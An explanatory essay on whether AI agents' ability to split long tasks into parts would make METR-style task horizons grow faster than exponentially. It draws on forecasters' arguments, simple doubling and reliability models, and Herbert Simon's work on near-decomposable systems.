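# Does hierarchical task decomposition imply superexponential growth in agent task horizons?

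## What a task horizon is and what counts as faster-than-exponential growth

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files or look things up, over many steps, without a person stepping in. Its task horizon, or time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. Forecasters quickly adopted it because the horizon of the best agents has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and an exponential trend is easy to extend.

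Some people expect task horizons to grow faster than exponentially. They reason that a long task is a collection of shorter ones, so an agent that has mastered decomposition (dividing a task into parts that it can do and check one at a time) should find it easier to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks than from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks. Its horizon would then double more and more quickly, and might eventually have no limit. Whether this follows depends on how the parts of a task depend on each other and how errors spread through them. It also depends on what "faster than exponential" means, since people use the phrase in several ways.

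### How METR measures a horizon

The measurement starts with how long tasks take people. For the founding paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person seconds, such as identifying which of four file names belongs to a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes. The goal of one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

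The researchers timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of experience on average, on most of these tasks. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks the researchers had no such times, so they estimated the lengths themselves.

Agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the founding paper, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each agent the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to its successes and failures:

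p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and p is the agent's chance of completing it. Fitting the curve gives h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80% on the same curve, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. On such a curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, a fifth as long, would have about a 35% chance of completing a four-hour task and about a 12% chance of completing a twenty-hour one.

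An agent's task horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do by how long they take people, not by how long the agent runs. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would write in several. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 12-hour figure describes tasks that would take an engineer that long, though the model may have needed far less time.

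A model with a two-hour horizon can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. METR's example is GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is someone new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer. On a small set of METR's own programming issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

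### Doubling times and the factor d

The doubling time is the calendar time the best agents' horizon takes to double. Using an enlarged task set in January 2026, METR estimated it at 131 days (just over four months) since 2023, compared with about seven months over the whole period since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced tasks that take people much longer still in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities remained on an exponential path. The growth rate is better established than the horizon of any single model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

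Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays the same and superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the last. The doubling-difficulty factor, d, expresses this difference as the ratio of the effort needed for one doubling to the effort needed for the previous one. If d is 1, every doubling is equally hard and growth is exponential. Doublings get easier if d is below 1 and harder if it is above 1.

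Suppose for the moment that effort is simply calendar time. The first doubling takes T, the next dT, the one after that d²T, and so on. With d below 1 these times add up to a finite sum even though there are infinitely many of them:

T + dT + d²T + … = T / (1 − d)

If T is four months and d is 0.9, the doublings last 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. Ten doublings multiply the horizon by 1,024 and take about 26 months, compared with 40 months if each took four. The infinite series of shrinking doublings also adds up to 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the superexponential curve goes to infinity by the
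time the exponential curve has risen 1,024-fold.

Small changes in d move these dates a great deal. With a first doubling of four months, the arithmetic gives:

| d | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold rise) | Time until the curve reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 64 months | never |
| 1 | 40 months | never |
| 0.95 | 32 months | 80 months |
| 0.9 | 26 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 18 months | 20 months |

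The curve differs little from an exponential at first. At d = 0.9, the first three doublings take just under 11 months, compared with 12 for an exponential.

Forecasts usually measure effort in something other than calendar time. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of how AI progress might unfold, applies d to effective training compute. This is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so better algorithms count as extra chips. If one doubling of the horizon takes a tenfold increase in effective compute and d is 0.9, the next doubling takes an increase by a factor of 10^0.9, or about eight, and the one after that a factor of about six and a half.

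If effective compute grows exponentially at a steady rate, these shrinking requirements make each horizon doubling take less time than the last. If compute growth slows, doubling times may not shrink. For example, if the rate of compute growth fell by a tenth with each horizon doubling, it would exactly cancel a d of 0.9, and horizons would grow exponentially over time. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model horizon growth as proportional to compute growth. Under OpenAI's projection of its own compute, their model has agents reaching a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend would suggest.

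The choice of d still affects forecasts considerably. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, ran the AI Futures Model with his own settings, then replaced superexponential growth with exponential growth and changed nothing else. The projected date at which AI fully automates an AI developer's coding became five years later, moving to 2034.

### Four outcomes that look alike

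Suppose the best agents have a horizon of ten hours, and horizons double every four months. After two years, or six doublings, the best agents have a horizon of 640 hours. Now suppose someone finds a much better way of getting agents to divide up their work.

One possibility is that the new method produces a single fourfold increase in the horizon, and growth then continues at the old pace. This is a real gain but not evidence of acceleration, because on a logarithmic chart the line shifts up and keeps its slope. After two years the horizon is 2,560 hours. It will always be four times what it would have been without the method, which is equivalent to being eight months ahead of schedule.

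The method might instead produce a faster exponential, with a doubling time that drops from four months to three and stays there. After two years this also gives 2,560 hours, so a single measurement on that date would not distinguish the two cases. Two years later, the faster exponential would be ahead of the other case by a factor of four. Even a visible change in slope may not last. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, and Kokotajlo's preferred explanation in the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast was that companies had begun to scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at an unsustainable rate. When such a spurt ends, the result is a one-off rise in horizons.

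Acceleration is a stronger claim than either, because each doubling must take less time than the one before for as long as the acceleration lasts. With d at 0.9, the ten-hour horizon reaches roughly 4,100 hours after two years. Acceleration need not make the horizon infinite by some finite date, though. The sum T / (1 − d) is finite because every doubling time is assumed to shrink by the same proportion. If the doublings instead take 4 months, then 4/2, 4/3, 4/4 and so on, ten of them fit into less than a year, far quicker than in the table's d = 0.8 row. Yet the sum of these times grows without limit, so the horizon is finite on every date. Doubling times could also fall to some minimum and stay there, in which case growth becomes exponential again, at a faster rate than before.

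An agent has an unbounded horizon on a given date if its chance of success stays above the threshold however long the task is. METR's formula cannot describe such an agent, because with any β above zero the fitted chance of success falls towards zero as tasks get longer. The curve would have to level off instead, and the level would determine which horizons are unbounded. For example, an agent whose success rate settles at 60% for very long tasks has an unbounded 50% horizon but a finite 80% horizon. A new agent could also have an unbounded horizon without any run of shortening doublings beforehand.

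It is hard to say what such a result would mean in practice. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most tasks that take people months require working with others. A horizon of three years, let alone an infinite one, is therefore an extrapolation to very long self-contained tasks, which hardly exist outside the test.

### Acceleration from the tasks and acceleration from research

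Shrinking doubling times can have two quite different causes, and the calendar does not distinguish them.

The question here is whether the nature of long tasks could cause superexponential growth. An agent that can do one-month tasks may already have most of the skills it needs for two-month tasks, so this doubling would take less progress than earlier ones did. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied a widely read scenario of rapid AI development in April 2025, includes this idea explicitly and applies it to horizon growth before counting any help that AI gives to AI research. Among its forecasters, Eli Lifland gave superexponential and exponential growth 45% each, and Nikola Jurkovic gave them 40% and 50%. Both gave 10% to growth that slows down.

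The other cause is research feedback. AI systems help build their successors, so algorithms improve sooner and effective compute rises faster. Doublings then take less calendar time, even if d is exactly 1 and long tasks are not special in any way. The effect may already be large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, and Newsroom America reported the result as a possible doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can do little to check the figure.

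If AI made progress twice as fast and its help then stayed constant, growth would still be exponential, but faster. Growth accelerates beyond that only if AI's help keeps increasing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes how this could happen. As machines take over the research, each new generation of AI takes less time to produce, and growth is superexponential while that time keeps falling. If the time can't fall below some minimum, growth settles into a very fast exponential and later runs into limits on the level of capability itself. In this account, a curve that reaches infinity in finite time may describe growth well for a while and then stop fitting.

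Plotting horizons against effective compute instead of dates would in principle separate the two causes. Research feedback makes effective compute grow faster but doesn't change how much of it each doubling of the horizon requires. If long tasks really do get easier, each doubling should require less effective compute than the one before, regardless of who or what did the research. Only this decline in required compute would support the argument from decomposition. A forecaster who believes in both effects has to avoid counting the same speed-up twice.

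### Dividing a task and putting it back together

Suppose a dental practice wants its patients to book appointments online. A programmer or an agent might divide the job into a database of free slots, a web page with a calendar, and a service that emails reminders. This is decomposition, and it can continue over several levels. For example, the reminder service splits into the text of the message and the code that sends it at the right time. The programmer also aims for intermediate results, called subgoals, such as getting a test booking made on the page to show up in the database. The programmer uses a subgoal to decide what to do next and to judge when that piece of work is finished.

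Integration is the work of joining the finished parts into a working whole. Suppose the calendar page records appointments in local time, but the reminder service reads them as universal time. Each part passes its own tests, but patients get emails with the wrong hour. This kind of mismatch may stay hidden until someone runs the entire system.

METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and nobody can trivially split it. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because anyone could hand them out to a thousand workers. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Work that is trivial to decompose therefore does not lengthen the horizon. Getting better at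 dividing work will lengthen an agent's horizon only if it helps with tasks whose parts depend on one another to some degree, and if the agent can also put the parts back together.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the task horizon measure, observed that agents often seemed to have the skills and knowledge for single steps but to struggle more with stringing many together.

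## The argument that long tasks are made of short ones

If agents fail at long tasks mainly because they combine steps badly, an agent that learned to combine them well might suddenly manage much longer tasks. Some forecasters argue for this on the grounds that people routinely break large projects into smaller parts. Others argue that planning seems to take much the same skills whether a project lasts a month or a year. Both arguments often appear alongside a claim unrelated to decomposition, that an AI better than people at everything must have an infinite horizon.

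### Projects that divide more easily as they grow

Cotra, who works at METR, compares how easily tasks of different lengths can be divided. An hour spent debugging a failing test is hard to divide among people, because each step depends on the one before and on the exact state of the code. A simple browser game that takes eight hours has recognisable components, but they depend on each other, and whoever writes the rules of the game soon needs to know how the graphics work. In a month-long project, different people can build the checkout page and the inventory panel at the same time. Even someone working alone may do better with a written design and a list of what is left. Teams nearly always split projects that take years of labour into milestones.

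She concludes that human work seems to become more decomposable as it gets longer. Few year-long projects are a single task in the way that an hour-long fix for a simple bug is, although a mathematician's year on one hard conjecture might be. Many big software projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If an extreme version of this is true, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Manager agents would spend their working week dividing up the current goal, other agents would carry out the pieces, and all of them would keep records good enough that no agent had to keep track of the whole project.

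A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, put the idea more simply: there should be some length T such that an orchestrating agent can cut any project into T-hour chunks, so a system that can do T-hour tasks can also do far longer ones. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that eight hours would be enough for most tasks. Once systems could do tasks of length T, the graph of task horizon over time would become vertical, though only for well-specified tasks that don't need a lot of computing.

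This prediction is about a threshold, T, and gives no reason to expect faster doublings below it. Horizons could grow at a steady exponential rate up to 80 hours and then jump, so neither a straight line nor an upward curve on METR's chart before that point would be evidence either way.

It also matters whether the 80 hours are measured on real work or on test tasks. The intuition is strongest for an agent that can do two weeks of real work in a company, but METR measures horizons on self-contained test tasks. In AI 2027, Lifland estimated that an AI able to replace a company's best programmers would need a horizon of about six months on real work, which he thought would correspond to ten years on an extended version of METR's tasks. If the same factor of 20 applied at shorter horizons, an agent would reach 80 hours on real work only when its measured horizon was about 1,600 hours.

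By March 2026, some evidence supported Cotra's view. Agents had written a C compiler and a web browser and moved a large game to a new platform, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but she thought agents already had horizons of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified software tasks like these.

Still, she thinks the extreme version probably won't fully work. Even on projects with a lot of formal tracking, it helps greatly if everyone has a feel for the bigger picture, which tickets don't fully capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that people without this understanding could carry it out might take two months. But agents are cheap and can do far more documentation and tracking than a human team would put up with. She expects the approach might work surprisingly well for a surprisingly large class of software.

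### Skills that serve a month as well as a year

The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* starts from human abilities, with the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who spent twenty years building Facebook without any single skill of planning twenty years ahead. He worked on one stage at a time, programming the site, then raising money, then hiring, and he regrouped when something went wrong. This took ordinary skills such as coding, and what the forecasters call meta-skills, such as learning new skills, combining them and working out which to use. The forecasters expect an AI to need more new skills to go from a one-second horizon to a one-day horizon than to go from one year to 100,000 years, although both steps take between 16 and 17 doublings.

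Lifland set out the fullest version in December 2025, in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. For simplicity, he sorts skills into specialised knowledge and "long-horizon agency". Work that takes months or years often follows a loop. The worker divides the task, attempts a part and moves on if the attempt succeeds. If it fails, the worker tries again or revises the plan. Doing this well takes skill in planning, dividing tasks, judging which directions are promising, and noticing and correcting mistakes. The worker uses the same skills within each part. Doubling a one-minute horizon therefore depends mostly on knowledge, while doubling a 1,000-year horizon depends mostly on running the loop well.

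Lifland argues that this leads to accelerating growth because the skills that long tasks require are more alike than the pieces of knowledge that short tasks require. For example, noticing that a plan has gone wrong helps with both graphics programming and tax returns, while knowing a graphics library helps only with the first. He expects progress on closely related skills to come more suddenly, so that horizon doublings that depend on them take less effective compute. His intuition is that the effect becomes substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months.

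Counting skills makes this more precise. Suppose an agent can do ten-hour tasks but not twenty-hour ones because it lacks 20 skills that only matter above ten hours. Suppose also that the next doubling requires 18 new skills and the one after that about 16. If the agent learns skills at a constant rate, each doubling takes 10% less effort than the last, so d is 0.9. People have finitely many skills, so an agent learning to match them must eventually run out of new ones to learn.

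But the effort for a doubling also depends on how hard each skill is to learn, and skills for long tasks may be harder. *Beyond The Last Horizon* itself points out that developers can have a model predict the next word billions of times, but a billion plays of a ten-hour video game take ten billion hours. Suppose each doubling requires 10% fewer new skills and each skill takes 15% more effort. Then d is 0.9 × 1.15, or about 1.04, and doublings get slightly harder. In a simple case where an agent learns only from whether it finished the whole task, doubling the length of tasks halves the number of lessons in a given amount of practice. Each doubling of the horizon then doubles the training needed, which makes d exactly 1.

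Critics also doubt that any skill lets people do projects of arbitrary length. A project of ten million human-years could well be harder than ten projects of a million human-years each, because somebody has to fit ten very intricate results together. The critics also point to chess, where programs' ratings did not rise faster and faster. By similar reasoning, one could have expected them to, because programs that had picked up general skills such as tactics would need fewer new skills to go from a rating of 3400 to 3500 than from 2400 to 2500.

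The forecasters reply that the chess comparison puts the human level in the wrong place. A rating of 3400 is far above any human player. In their view, an AI that can do tasks that would take top experts a million years is roughly at the level of a top expert, and one that can do ten-million-year tasks is only very slightly better. In chess ratings, that is like going from 2799.99 to 2799.991, where 2800 is about the best a human achieves. Someone who can make steady progress on a hard problem for a million years needs no new planning skills to continue.

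The two sides disagree largely because they have different intuitions about projects that nobody has attempted. The reply is most persuasive at task lengths that don't matter for forecasts. Lifland himself finds that a ten-hour programming task often involves considerably more planning and error correction than a one-hour task, so longer tasks still require new skills at that scale. The dispute is over whether this has mostly stopped by the time tasks take a week, a month or a year.

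Evidence about people is of limited help here. AI 2027 suggests that, for people, the gap in difficulty between one-month and two-month tasks seems smaller than the gap between one-day and two-day tasks. But it leaves open whether this carries over to AIs, which had so far done better through knowledge than through general reasoning. Hiring is a similar case. An employer may hire someone for years after a week's trial, and this works reasonably well, probably because most adults who apply can already organise themselves over months, so the trial only has to show whether they know the job. We don't know whether an agent can keep going for months, so a good week is much weaker evidence that it can do the job.

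### The argument from an infinite horizon

Kwa and colleagues argued in the founding paper on time horizons that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have an infinite horizon. If a system succeeds at least 80% of the time on every task that human experts can complete, however long, its 80% horizon is infinite by definition. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so if such a system ever arrives, horizons must have grown faster than exponentially at some point. AI Futures Project gives this as its reason for using a superexponential curve. METR called the argument a good one in January 2026, but said there is little data on how superexponential the growth will be.

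The conclusion does not depend on decomposition. It would hold even if no long task could be divided, provided the AI was good enough to do such tasks whole.

The logic is sound but of little use for forecasting, because horizons could grow exponentially until the month before AGI arrives and then jump to infinity. AI Futures Project accepts that something close to this is conceivable, though its best guess is that growth will speed up noticeably earlier. The argument also gives no reason to expect AGI sooner. Anyone who expected AGI when the exponential trend reached one year has, if anything, learned that AGI requires more than that. A reader who trusts the exponential trend could equally conclude that the current path does not lead to AGI.

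Another problem is that METR grades agents by the share of tasks they complete, not by whether they do better than people. An AI could beat people at every task length and still have a finite horizon if its success rate fell as tasks got longer. *Beyond The Last Horizon* notes that METR's human testers technically had a horizon of about one hour, which the forecasters attributed to people's unwillingness to spend months on artificial tasks for limited pay. An AI that matched those testers at every length would also have a horizon of about one hour.

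Small error rates have a similar effect. Suppose an AI completes million-year tasks 99% of the time, and that a longer task is a series of these, all of which must succeed. Its chance of success is about 90% for a series of ten and 50% for a series of 69. So even this AI has a finite 50% horizon, of about 69 million years. Longer tasks in a test are also more likely to contain an ambiguity or bug that makes them impossible to complete.

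The AI Futures Project responds by specifying more precisely what an AI has to do. It keeps METR's human working time as the measure of task length, but also requires the AI to work at least as fast as a typical human coder at the company, with computing power in proportion to the human labour it replaces. A longer task therefore comes with more time and computing power. For an AI with better long-horizon skills than people, the project considers three possibilities. The success rate might rise with task length, or it might fall but level off above 80%, and either would give an infinite 80% horizon. It might instead drop below 80% at some extreme length, which the project thinks is substantially less likely than the others but doesn't dismiss.

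To support this they imagine human coders working 100 times faster than normal. If a normal attempt succeeds with probability p, and the fast coders can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success when they see one, their chance of succeeding is

1 − (1 − p)^100

Even if p is only 2%, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 87%. But this calculation depends on p staying at 2% however long the task is. If p keeps falling towards zero as tasks get longer, a hundred attempts extend the horizon without making it infinite. Attempts by the same people also tend to share the same blind spots, and it may not be obvious at the end of a long project whether it has succeeded.

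Grading AIs directly against people gives infinity more easily. In a discussion on its blog, AI Futures Project pointed a sceptical reader to a toy model in which the quality of work rises in a straight line with the time spent on it. The AI starts higher than a person, because it can do more off the top of its head, but its line is less steep. Its horizon is the time at which the person catches up:

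horizon = (AI's head start) / (human rate of improvement − AI's rate of improvement)

Suppose the AI starts ten points ahead and the person gains one point an hour more than the AI. The person catches up after ten hours, so the AI's horizon is ten hours. If the AI's head start stays the same but the difference in hourly gains shrinks by a tenth of a point each year, the horizon is 20 hours after five years, 50 after eight and 100 after nine. After ten years the lines are parallel, so the person never catches up. The AI's horizon becomes infinite even though the AI has improved at a constant pace. The reader objected that quality eventually levels off for any finite mind. The forecaster agreed, but said that curved lines led to the same qualitative conclusion.

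*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data but compares models with the reliability of METR's human testers instead of a fixed 50% success rate. Horizons have risen much more steeply on this measure, so some of the disagreement about superexponential growth is about which quantity people are forecasting.

The same reader also argued that a superhuman AI doesn't need an infinite horizon. A software engineer might work for 40 years and spend a quarter of that time engineering software, which amounts to ten years of uninterrupted work. An AI that could do ten-year tasks with 80% reliability would already exceed what any one engineer achieves in a career, and its horizon could keep growing exponentially to 100 or 1,000 years. The forecaster called this view reasonable and noted that the project's model can represent it by setting d to 1 and lowering the horizon required for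 full automation.

Very long horizons are also hard to interpret because METR bases a task's length on the people who succeed. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed before him. If an AI failed to prove an equally hard conjecture, it would be odd to say it couldn't do what people can do in seven years, since nearly all people would fail too. So an AI with a ten-year horizon may already have nothing left to learn from human experts.

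### Four premises

The infinite-horizon argument is thus at best a reason to expect acceleration eventually. Forecasts depend on what happens between days and years, and for that range the case rests on how tasks divide. It needs four premises:

1. Long tasks divide into parts that interact weakly with each other.
2. The agent can find the division for less than the cost of doing the task.
3. Errors in the parts, or in integration, do not ruin the whole.
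4. The same skill serves at every scale.

Cotra's point amounts to a claim that large software projects satisfy premise 1, which the economist Herbert Simon called near-decomposability. For example, the people building the checkout page may only need to know whether an item is in stock. If they also had to understand most of the inventory system, their part would no longer be a short task.

Her doubt about the two months of planning bears on premise 2. A six-month project is about 1,000 working hours, and two months are about 330. An agent with an 80-hour horizon could not do the planning, so it could not hand out the pieces. It would need a 330-hour horizon, which decomposition would then roughly triple to 1,000. If planning took a third of the work at every scale, the gain would be threefold at every scale, a one-off increase that would not accelerate growth. Decomposition would give more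 than this one-off gain only if planning took up a smaller share of larger projects or agents could divide the planning as well.

There is little evidence to settle which is true. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog suggested that an agent might need a much shorter horizon to build a scaffold (the software around a model that manages its work) than to do the tasks the scaffold makes possible. A good scaffold could split a problem into checkable parts, catch errors early and save progress along the way. The reader also worried that a scaffold designed by a limited agent might just move the difficulty elsewhere. Lifland replied that METR had since compared several scaffolds and was somewhat more confident that its tests brought out what models can do. That makes a large gain from a better scaffold less likely with existing models, but it doesn't show how the amount of planning grows with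 the size of a project.

In Lifland's loop, a worker tries again only after noticing a failure. If every part passes its own tests, as the dental practice's calendar and reminder service did, nobody will try again. Premise 3 is easy to overlook because the loop seems to take care of errors.

Critics of meta-skills reject premise 4. Splitting a program into functions and splitting a three-year product plan among several teams are both decomposition, but it isn't obvious that someone who has learned to do one can do the other. Premise 4 is needed to conclude that growth accelerates, because even if the other three premises hold, decomposition might only multiply the length of tasks an agent can complete by a fixed factor.

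### What the premises imply about growth

A small model makes the difference clear. Let h be the length of task an agent can do directly, without dividing it. Suppose the agent can divide a task into b parts of equal length, divide each of those into b parts again, and continue for L levels. If everything goes well, its horizon is

H = h · b^L

If h is 8 hours and b is 10, one level of decomposition gives a horizon of 80 hours, two give 800, and three give 8,000, or about four years of full-time work. Decomposition looks so powerful in this model because each extra level lengthens the horizon as much as about 3.3 doublings would.

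The effect on growth depends on how L changes. Suppose h doubles every four months. If agents then learn to manage two levels instead of none, their horizon gets a one-off 100-fold increase, but afterwards it still doubles every four months. Growth also remains exponential if L stays at two and the number of parts each task is divided into, b, doubles every year. This adds two doublings a year to the three from h, so the doubling time is shorter.

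Now suppose agents master one more level every year. Each year brings three doublings from h and 3.3 from the new level, so the horizon doubles about every 1.9 months. That doubling time stays constant as long as the levels keep coming at that pace, so growth is still exponential even though agents keep getting better at decomposition.

For growth to accelerate, the levels have to come faster and faster. If agents master one new level in the first year, two in the second and three in the third, the doubling time falls from 1.9 months to 1.2 and then to 0.9. Premise 4 matters here because levels would come faster if what an agent learned at one level made the next one easier. If all growth came from new levels and each level multiplied the horizon by ten, the forecasters' d of 0.9 would mean that every level took about 30% less effort than the one before (0.9^3.3 is about 0.7). That is a fairly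 strong claim about how much of the skill of managing months of work carries over to managing years.

In the extreme case, an agent needs to learn only one skill to manage any number of levels. Once it learns that skill, L jumps from a small number to infinity, and the horizon becomes infinite too. This is the vertical line that the Redwood Research blog's reader expected, and it could come after years of steady exponential growth.

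All of these figures assume that every division is right. Planning costs are not a problem in the model as long as no single division takes longer than 8 hours. A three-level project requires one division at the top, ten below it and a hundred below those, 111 in all, and at 8 hours each they take 888 hours, or 11% of the 8,000 hours of work. Reliability is a much bigger problem. Suppose each division is right 99% of the time, the agents carry out all the parts perfectly, and nobody repairs a bad division. The project succeeds only if every division is right:

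| Levels | Length of project | Divisions | Chance of success if each is right 99% of the time | Failure rate per division that gives a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 hours | 1 | 99% | 50% |
| 2 | 800 hours | 11 | 90% | 6% |
| 3 | 8,000 hours | 111 | 33% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 80,000 hours | 1,111 | about 0.001% | 0.06% |

An agent that divides tasks correctly 99 times out of 100 can therefore handle two levels comfortably but not three, even if it uses the same skill at each. Each level after the second requires a failure rate about ten times lower than the one before. If failure rates halve at regular intervals, agents also gain levels at regular intervals, and task horizons grow exponentially at a faster rate. So premise 4 doesn't produce superexponential growth on its own. For that, agents must also repair bad divisions, or their failure rates must fall faster than exponentially.

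The model underestimates agents by ignoring that a manager who sees a plan isn't working can change it before the money runs out. But it also assumes, in agents' favor, that 8,000 hours of work can be divided into a thousand pieces that agents can finish separately and then simply put together.

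## Near-decomposability: when parts can be worked on separately

Agents can finish a thousand pieces separately only if work on one piece rarely disturbs the others. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gave the classic reasons to expect this of complex systems. Simon observed that many such systems are hierarchies, meaning they consist of subsystems, which consist of smaller subsystems, and so on. A hierarchy in this sense doesn't need anyone in charge. Cells form tissues and tissues form organs, and a book has chapters, which have sections, which have sentences. A hierarchy is nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within each subsystem and weakly, though not negligibly, across subsystems.

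### Strong blocks and weak links

Simon's example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators, while thin partitions split each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room have nearly the same temperature a few hours later, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building has one temperature.

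*Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Simon and Ando, 1961) works out the mathematics of near-decomposability in what later authors call the Simon–Ando theorem. A nearly decomposable system behaves like two simpler systems combined. One is a set of independent subsystems. The other has a single variable for each subsystem, such as the average temperature of each room in a building. In the short run, each subsystem changes almost as if the others did not exist. In the long run, the others matter, but only through their aggregates, so one temperature reading per room is enough to predict what happens next.

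A small case shows how this works. Rooms A and B have two cubicles each. Each row of the matrix gives the weights for calculating a cubicle's temperature an hour from now as an average of the current temperatures:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **A2** | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| **B2** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

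The large numbers form two blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and the 0.01s represent the weak heat flow through the wall. Suppose the cubicles start at 30, 20, 16 and 14 degrees. An hour later A1 is at 0.69 × 30 + 0.29 × 20 + 0.01 × 16 + 0.01 × 14 = 26.8 degrees. After five hours both cubicles in room A are at about 24 degrees and both in room B are at about 16. The temperature difference within a room shrinks by 60% an hour, but the difference between the rooms shrinks by only 4%. It therefore takes about 100 hours for all four cubicles to come within a tenth of a degree of 20.

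Room A's average temperature an hour from now is 0.98 times its current average plus 0.02 times room B's, regardless of which of B's cubicles is warmer.

Someone who ignored the weak links altogether would predict that room A's average stays at 25 degrees for ever. The error in this prediction depends on the strength of the links and on how much time has passed (the weights inside the rooms change slightly from row to row, so that each set still adds up to 1):

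| Strength of each weak link | Error after 1 hour | After 10 hours | After 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 degrees | 0.2 degrees | 1.7 degrees |
| 0.01 | 0.2 degrees | 1.7 degrees | 4.9 degrees |
| 0.1 | 2.0 degrees | 5.0 degrees | 5.0 degrees |

The error can't exceed 5 degrees, because both rooms end up at 20. Until the error gets close to that limit, a link ten times as strong produces about the same error in a tenth of the time.

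Tifenbach gives a similar rule in a thesis on random processes. If a process has at most probability ε of leaving a block of states at each step, it stays inside for s steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^s. Suppose a programmer's component has a 1% chance each day of needing a change because of something elsewhere in the project. The chance that it needs no such change is 82% over a month of 20 working days and 8% over a year of 250.

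This is a problem for premise 1, because long projects give weak links time to matter. The comparison with a building suggests that agents on a year-long project would have to exchange summaries along the way rather than work in isolation until the end. A project differs from a building, though, and Simon himself thought that "application would be too strong a term" for what his theories offered other fields.

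Summaries can also introduce error. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) derives an upper bound on the error from replacing a random process with a smaller model. If the smaller model is itself a proper random process, the bound is the initial error plus a fixed amount for every step. The actual error may be far below the bound, and for the two room averages it is zero because the cubicles are so alike. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, related the accuracy of the Simon–Ando approximation to the strongest coupling between blocks and to how tightly connected each block is internally.

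For task horizons, a lot depends on how quickly the links between pieces weaken as the pieces get larger. In chemistry they weaken considerably. Simon gives 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole for typical covalent bonds, which hold molecules together, and about 10 for hydrogen bonds, which often act between molecules. If the links between pieces of a project also became ten times weaker whenever the pieces became ten times longer, a 20-day piece would be as likely to be finished undisturbed as a two-day piece. Work would then divide equally well at every scale, which would be consistent with a constant gain from each level of decomposition. For projects to divide more easily as they grow, as Cotra thinks they do, the links would have to weaken faster than this.

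### The two watchmakers

Simon used a parable to explain why hierarchies are so common. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora makes subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and then joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When the phone rings, he loses only the assembly he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

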